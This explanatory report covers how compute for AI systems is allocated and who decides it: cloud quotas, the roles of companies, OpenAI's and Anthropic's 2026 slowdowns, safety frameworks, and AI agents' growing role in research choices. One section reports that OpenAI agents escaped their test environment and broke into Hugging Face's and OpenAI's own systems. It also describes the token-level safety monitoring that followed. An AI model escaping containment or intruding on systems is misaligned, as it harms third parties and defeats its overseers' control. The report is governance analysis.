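# Who Decides When an AI System Gets More Computing Power

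## What counts as giving an AI system more compute, and who takes part?

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run an AI system, and the word also covers the chips that provide it. Data and algorithms, the other main technical inputs to AI, are easy to copy and cost almost nothing to share. A chip, however, sits in one building and can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use its processing power, and that whoever holds the chip can generally shut others out.

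An AI system gets more compute only when somebody makes it available. A company might sign a lease, close a product, or raise an account's limit. Software now handles some of these steps, and whether AI systems themselves decide any of them depends a lot on the step.

### Units and uses

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model's outputs improve. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and for them researchers commonly estimate the size of a training run, the computation that sets the parameters, with a simple formula:

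training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can in theory perform 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, a single H100 would take about 96 years to train the model. Ten thousand of them would take three and a half days, and in practice longer, because chips rarely reach their full rate.

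Several companies make AI chips, so analysts convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking. Companies often state their capacity as electrical power instead. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

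Developers use compute for training runs, research experiments and inference. In experiments, researchers test a new design or training method before they commit to a large run. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than its training took. But companies run many copies at once, and by the same account inference already used most of the world's AI compute, though the split inside a leading developer can be quite different.

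### Three kinds of expansion

The simplest way to give a system more compute is to build or rent **new capacity**. In September 2026, days after launching its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan to new subscribers because it lacked the machines to serve them. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists the capacity the company had planned: at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and 10 gigawatts of custom chips developed with Broadcom. Together, these plans amount to more than thirteen times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. But deliveries were due to start only in the second half of 2026, and no contract could supply the missing machines that week.

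**Reallocation** moves existing capacity from one model or project to another. In March 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video-generation app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using significant compute while the company was prioritising products for businesses. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reported that OpenAI cited trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Ending Sora could give OpenAI's other work more compute without the company buying new chips. Companies that own both data centres and an AI laboratory also have to divide capacity between the laboratory and outside customers. Google rents some of its compute to the rival developer Anthropic, so its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use those machines.

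The remaining kind, **run-time draw**, happens while a system is at work. The system may take on more servers as users arrive, or it may use more tokens on each task, since current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, and between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A model that uses a million tokens on a task draws ten times the compute of one that uses 100,000, with the same parameters and on the same chips. Astra, which can operate a desktop computer, uses up subscribers' allowances faster than OpenAI's previous flagship did.

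When an AI system draws more computing power at run time, it uses existing machines. If enough systems do this at once, their operators have to reallocate machines, buy more or turn some users away. In the Astra episode, heavy use exhausted the available capacity, and OpenAI refused new subscribers and then set about adding more.

### Four acts behind every expansion

In every expansion, someone *requests* the compute, someone *authorises* it, someone *pays* for it and someone *supplies* it. These four acts are easy to confuse because the same person or firm may perform several of them.

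Suppose a clothing retailer runs a customer-service agent on twenty servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps; this one reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds. In late November, complaints triple.

The request comes from autoscaling software, which adds or removes servers by a fixed rule as demand changes. The retailer's engineers have set a maximum, say forty servers, and AWS's *What is Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling?* explains that the software never exceeds it. An engineer therefore authorised servers twenty-one to forty when setting that maximum weeks earlier.

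Running sixty servers would require two more permissions. Somebody at the retailer has to raise the maximum, and AWS, which sets a quota for each service, has to let the account run that many machines. The retailer can request a higher quota on a web page or with a typed command, so a program can send the request as easily as a person can. AWS may approve the request, deny it or grant part of it, and an increase may take a couple of days to take effect. In November 2025 AWS (2025) announced a feature that adjusts quotas automatically according to the customer's usage. A customer who switches it on gets warnings at 80 and 95 per cent of the quota, and the software can then file the request, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. Approval is still not certain, and if the automatic route fails, AWS's *Automatic Management FAQ* tells the customer to apply manually.

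The retailer pays only for what it uses. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* states that a higher limit costs nothing. Charges begin when the customer launches servers, so one person can authorise more compute weeks before someone else pays for it. An engineer who requests a generous quota in October commits no money, and the bill arrives after the software has used the quota.

AWS supplies the machines, and it can do so only if it has idle ones. A quota is permission to use machines, so a customer with a quota and enough money can still go without if none are available. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had capped use of its Gemini models by Meta, the owner of Facebook, because Google could not provide as much capacity as Meta wanted. According to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently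 and was shifting work to a model of its own. Both companies declined to comment.

The retailer's AI agent did nothing to get itself more compute. It answered customers, while a simple rule triggered the requests for servers within limits that people had set. Scaling can be automatic without an AI system deciding on it, and much of the automation in cloud computing follows simple rules like this one. If the retailer gave the agent the password to its AWS account, the agent could send the quota request itself, and an AI system would then be performing one of the four acts. AWS would still decide on the quota and supply the machines, and the retailer would still pay.

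### The actors

The retailer is a *deployer*: it puts a model to work, often through a service run by the *developer* that trained the model. The *operator*, which may be either of them, runs the system and holds its accounts and credentials. A *cloud provider* such as AWS rents out computers in its data centres, and a *chip maker* such as Nvidia supplies the hardware inside them. *States* take part less directly. Sastry and colleagues cite subsidies for chip manufacturing of about $50 billion each from the United States and the European Union, and the American rules of October 2022 that banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. Using control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or limit AI is called *compute governance*.

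The table sets out what each actor usually does.

| Actor | New capacity | Reallocation | Run-time draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests, authorises its own spending, pays | Requests, authorises, and supplies from its own projects | Authorises through usage limits; supplies the model to deployers |
| Deployer | Requests, authorises its own spending and pays, if it rents servers itself | Requests and authorises among its own tasks | Authorises through a maximum or a budget; pays |
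| Operator (a developer or deployer) | Requests through the account it holds | Supplies, by switching machines over | Requests, by hand or through software |
| Cloud provider | Authorises the contract; supplies | Usually none, unless it also owns the developer | Authorises through quotas; supplies |
| Chip maker | Supplies | None | None |
| State | Sometimes pays, through subsidies; can withhold authorisation, through export controls | Usually none | Usually none |

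Some companies fit more than one row. Google develops models, rents out computers and designs chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats owning compute and using it as separate questions.

Who pays for compute is also an unreliable guide to who controls it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, according to Epoch AI, whereas OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay for the machines Microsoft used to run its models. A developer may also lack operational control over the compute a cloud company uses to run its models, in which case it cannot move the machines to research even if it pays for them.

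### Formal and real authority

The table records who has the right to perform each act, but someone else may effectively make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". A subordinate can have real authority without formal authority when they know much more than their superior. The superior could overrule any proposal, but knows too little to choose well and so does better to approve it than to risk choosing something worse.

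In their model, E is the probability that the superior learns what the options are worth, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. The subordinate's choice prevails when the subordinate is informed and the superior is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If a manager at the retailer has time to investigate one server request in five, and a forecasting program correctly assesses the options nine times in ten, the program's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the requests, although the manager signs every one. Overload and urgency both lower E, and requests for compute are often numerous and urgent.

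Aghion and Tirole were writing about human organisations. Their arithmetic doesn't depend on the subordinate being a person, but their result assumes that the two sides' interests overlap enough for approval to be worthwhile on average. If the subordinate were an AI system, somebody would have to establish that overlap first.

### Why it matters who decides

More compute has generally meant more capable models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that, for models from the same developer and release period, ten times the training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 69. Among the best models of their time, compute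 accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. The top model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

Compute mattered less away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explained about a third of the variation, and among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, rather low score fell fifty-fold. The study measures only training compute, so it leaves out what a model gains from longer thinking at run time. It also leaves out the compute used for experiments to develop better methods. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers with more compute can test more ideas.

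More compute also lets more copies of a system work at once. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it believed the company was using for inference. It used the hardware's capacity and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then divided this by the number of tokens that match a person's working day, which it calculated both from the speed of human thought and from GPT-5's token use on timed software tasks. The result was about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, and the estimate covers only tasks that 2025 models could already do. The link to hardware is more certain than the total, because twice the chips will run about twice the copies if the model and its efficiency stay the same.

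There is not enough compute for everyone who wants it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. While that lasts, much of the compute that one system gains will be unavailable to others.

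## Who decides inside an AI company?

A company that trains frontier models, the most capable of their time, allocates its compute in stages. The board and the chief executive commit to capacity, often years before the machines are running. Senior managers split that capacity between customers and research, and research leaders divide the research share among projects. Teams then compete for chips, and a team that gets fewer than it asked for runs smaller experiments or waits.

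OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in a 2025 interview who allocated the company's computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided how to split it between products and research. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share, and a small operations team reassigned chips from projects that were winding down to new ones.

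Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises a later interview in which Brockman said a hard compute budget forced OpenAI to rank its projects. The top two were a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and the company didn't have enough compute to support even those two at once. OpenAI gave Sora's allocation to another line of models.

Lower-priority projects can have permission and still lack computing power. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a former senior employee recalled some willingness in theory to support other kinds of research, but found it very hard to direct resources to that work: "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

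Senior leaders have formal authority over the whole chain, but they can't know what each experiment is worth. Real authority over small allocations therefore tends to lie with research leaders and the teams themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. Senior leaders have good reason to examine large allocations, though, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months displaces a lot of other work.

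### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made a rare public promise to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to "superalignment" over four years. This was research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent.

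The wording had left the company a lot of discretion. "To date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so the promised amount would shrink as a share of a growing total. If capacity doubled every year, it would be a fortieth of the total after three years. The promise also had no yearly schedule. When managers turned down a request in the first year, the team could not show that the company had broken its promise, because three years remained.

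### Where research compute goes

Outsiders mostly hear about the final training run, which produces the released model, but it accounts for a small part of what developers spend on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
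|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the rest of that year. Press reports on these documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the cost of the research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total for R&D compute $5 billion. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D accounted for nearly three quarters of its compute spending.

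Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each model released up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. It estimated that the final runs of all the released models together cost roughly $500 million.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the size of each model's training:

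cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that training achieves. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million if each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, runs at 25 per cent utilisation and costs $2 an hour.

These shares are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share drops to around 12 per cent. The estimates also count money rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers track down failures. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. But even at MiniMax, less than a quarter of the money went to final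 runs.

Spending outside final training runs went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research, and models that the companies never released. A final run is one large decision, and the company eventually announces the result, but the other spending involves many smaller decisions about which ideas to test, at what size and for how long, and companies rarely publish them. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether a developer has slowed down, because the developer could postpone a final run and spend just as much on experiments in the meantime.

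### OpenAI's slowdown in summer 2026

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of such a shift in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a software service that its training depended on, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

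The company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL trains a model by trial and error, rewarding desired results. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer while researchers trained smaller models and tested the safeguards on them. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

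A second restriction followed on 7 August. After internal tests of the unreleased Astra model, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's own safety framework then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra could run only in research environments with stricter security, and many of its jobs stopped until engineers had moved them, starting with safety and alignment jobs.

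OpenAI restarted the held run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company says people made these decisions. Its researchers delegate a growing amount of coding to agents, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The slowdown also led OpenAI to use much more compute for safety. Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use and can alert staff. The rules cover all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much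 compute as the inference it monitors, so a job that needs 1,000 chips for inference needs about 200 more for monitoring. The company said it would not pass the cost on to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, so the total compute used for monitoring is unknown.

Monitoring also changed who can stop a job. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The staff on call can therefore interrupt work that senior leaders have approved. They rely on automated detectors to alert them, so the detectors also have some influence over what keeps running.

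OpenAI also measured where the compute went. In the week after the restriction of 7 August, the number of GPUs (AI chips) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. If A is what Astra-class models had before that week and O is what the other classes had, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

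Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the total. A week later they used about a tenth, though the total had fallen by only about 2 per cent.

Researchers whose Astra jobs had stopped found other uses for the chips. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally flow to other research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that the figures also measure how much a safety restriction achieves in a company that wants it to work. The cut of more than half in one week did a good deal to contain Astra but very little to slow AI development overall, at least in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. The July shutdown, by contrast, hit infrastructure that many projects shared, and RL training compute fell sharply because there was nowhere else to run the jobs.

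### Frameworks as conditions on scaling

The August restriction followed a rule that OpenAI had written in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the precautions the company will take, but the frameworks differ in how directly they restrict further training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for a model that reaches the Critical threshold. Forlini describes a commitment to pause development at that point while the company works out those safeguards. For cyber capabilities, a model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation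 to the company's leadership. The leadership decides, and the board can reverse its decision.

Anthropic makes fewer commitments to stop. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, commits the company to delays in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain from compute and better methods combined, a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain.

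In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if one competitor is close behind and careless. This may well be the usual case, since Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

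Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development plans go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve continuing only when the justification relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies already create.

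The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find this case adequate before general release. A similar review applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. These reviews mainly govern the release and internal use of finished models, and affect the next training run less directly.

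| Framework | Main condition | Who signs off | Who can overrule or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The board can reverse decisions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Strong argument that risks are contained, if Anthropic has a clear lead; precautions equal to competitors', if theirs are all strong | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust | The board approves changes after consulting the trust |
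| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adequate safety case before general release and some internal uses | Internal governance bodies | Google can revise the framework itself |

### Can a company rewrite its own conditions?

All three companies can revise their own policies and have done so. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In earlier versions, the company committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version removed that commitment and turned the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

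OpenAI also announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August, eleven days after Astra triggered it. The company said models were reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can also keep its conditions and judge for itself that it has met them. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, found the model's safeguards sufficient for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already objected that the document was not much of a commitment because it did not specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

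The companies reply, first, that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic found that a three-month testing schedule had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks. Some of Anthropic's revisions have also made its policy stricter. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. OpenAI's new monitoring covers training runs that its earlier system left out. A ban on revisions would have blocked these changes as well as the ones that loosened the rules.

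Their other reply is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest precautions set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. OpenAI likewise reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that this reasoning ignores many of the effects a pause by one company could have.

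GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research organisation that studies AI policy, took a middle position. It favoured honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That concern is reasonable, because when each company makes its restraint depend on what the others do, one company weakening its commitments gives the rest a reason to do the same.

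The companies' conduct in 2026 gives their reply some support. OpenAI held back its largest run and accepted what it called great cost and delays to frontier research. In August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Three months later it changed course. Its chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety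 projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Judging by OpenAI's experience, the chips meant for the delayed run were probably used for other work.

These choices required sacrifices, but the leaders who made them could also reverse them. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, and expected its durability to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Amodei's own proposals also reflect market pressure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes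 a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

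## How much of that decision has passed to AI systems?

In 2026, people made the decisions to pause runs, move chips and delay training. AI systems can influence such decisions without making them, because they now suggest experiments, write the code, monitor the runs and summarise the results for the people who decide.

OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure includes agents running side by side and the subagents that other agents start. Because the figure measures running time, an agent that spends three hours pursuing a mistake adds three hours to the total.

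The agents also use a lot of compute. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day. A researcher starts the first agent, but that agent may start others, so the agents partly determine how much compute is used.

OpenAI has built what it calls a research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

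OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Resource allocation falls under deciding. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, although their use for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown since January. OpenAI says people still choose the research directions, judge the results, and make the decisions on scaling, pausing and deployment.

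Token counts are weak evidence for that position, because planning takes few words. A recommendation to keep 10,000 chips on a run for another week fits in one sentence and covers 1.68 million chip-hours, while the code for the run may fill hundreds of pages. A recommendation that a manager ignored also counts the same as one that the manager followed. An agent that analyses five experiments and reports the two most promising has influenced the next allocation, even though its tokens count as analysis. A record of who first proposed each run, and whether anyone changed the proposal, would be better evidence of who decides.

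### From running experiments to choosing them

Anthropic published comparable figures later in September, saying that its model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats compute allocation as a separate measurement, alongside the company's ability to oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. The 26 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude allocates that share of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these figures, which would give outsiders a better view than a company's own summary.

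An earlier account, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describes Claude's growing role in research. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. It could match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but its judgement about which goals to pursue still had large gaps.

Anthropic tested part of that judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the test doesn't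 show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general. The improvement between models is more informative because both were tested on the same moments.

In another project, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

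In that project, people decided that the project should get the compute, and agents decided how to use it. Anthropic found a similar division among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, where people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

Influence over the decision can also start passing to AI systems well before an agent can do a researcher's whole job. METR, which evaluates AI models, made a related point about speed in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. It objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it is fully automated. METR also warned that surveys asking staff how much AI speeds them up rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

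### How well can a model choose experiments?

Researchers call the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results "research taste." *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well a researcher designs and interprets experiments by how much compute they need to reach a given result.

The test consists of eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the experiment code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

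Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, at least two on each task, and could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the best expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed, for the same score

If the expert takes all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model passes that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never reaches the expert's score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that average, a result that takes the expert 40 chip-hours would take Opus 5.5 about 17, with a range of 9 to 35 across the confidence interval. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary. Since December 2025,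 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

Choosing experiments well here means learning more from each hour of chip time. A good researcher skips runs with predictable results, stops those that have clearly failed, and uses the time for tests that could change the plan. If Opus 5.5 did this as well on a company's real projects, a manager who insisted that people choose the experiments would need more than twice the chip time to reach the same results. That is a strong reason to let a model choose experiments within a project, especially when other teams are waiting for the chips.

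TasteVal's results are a much weaker reason to let a model divide chips among projects. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a clear score to improve, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems deserve compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tests also used one chip at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware, and doesn't show that a model could get that result from half the chips in a large cluster.

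The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. But Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An allocator with this habit could mistake luck for progress and give more chips to the wrong idea. The analysis found no invented methods in 540 official submissions from models, only tuned, combined or modified versions of known ones. It found none in the human submissions either, so the experts had no advantage in this respect on these tasks.

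A separate Anthropic benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to testing the choice between projects. It consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and models do worse. But people, unlike the models, could discuss and revise their judgements. The answers also come from human preferences rather than the results of the research, so a model that judged proposals better than the people whose preferences were used would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

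### An AI-written rule for assigning machines

Google has gone further with the narrower decision of which machine should run a job. Its scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines across its data centres. If a job uses up a machine's memory but leaves processors idle, no other job can use those processors until memory becomes free. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found a rule that reduces this waste. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best programs become the starting point for new proposals.

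The rule compares what a job needs with what each machine has free. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory, then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

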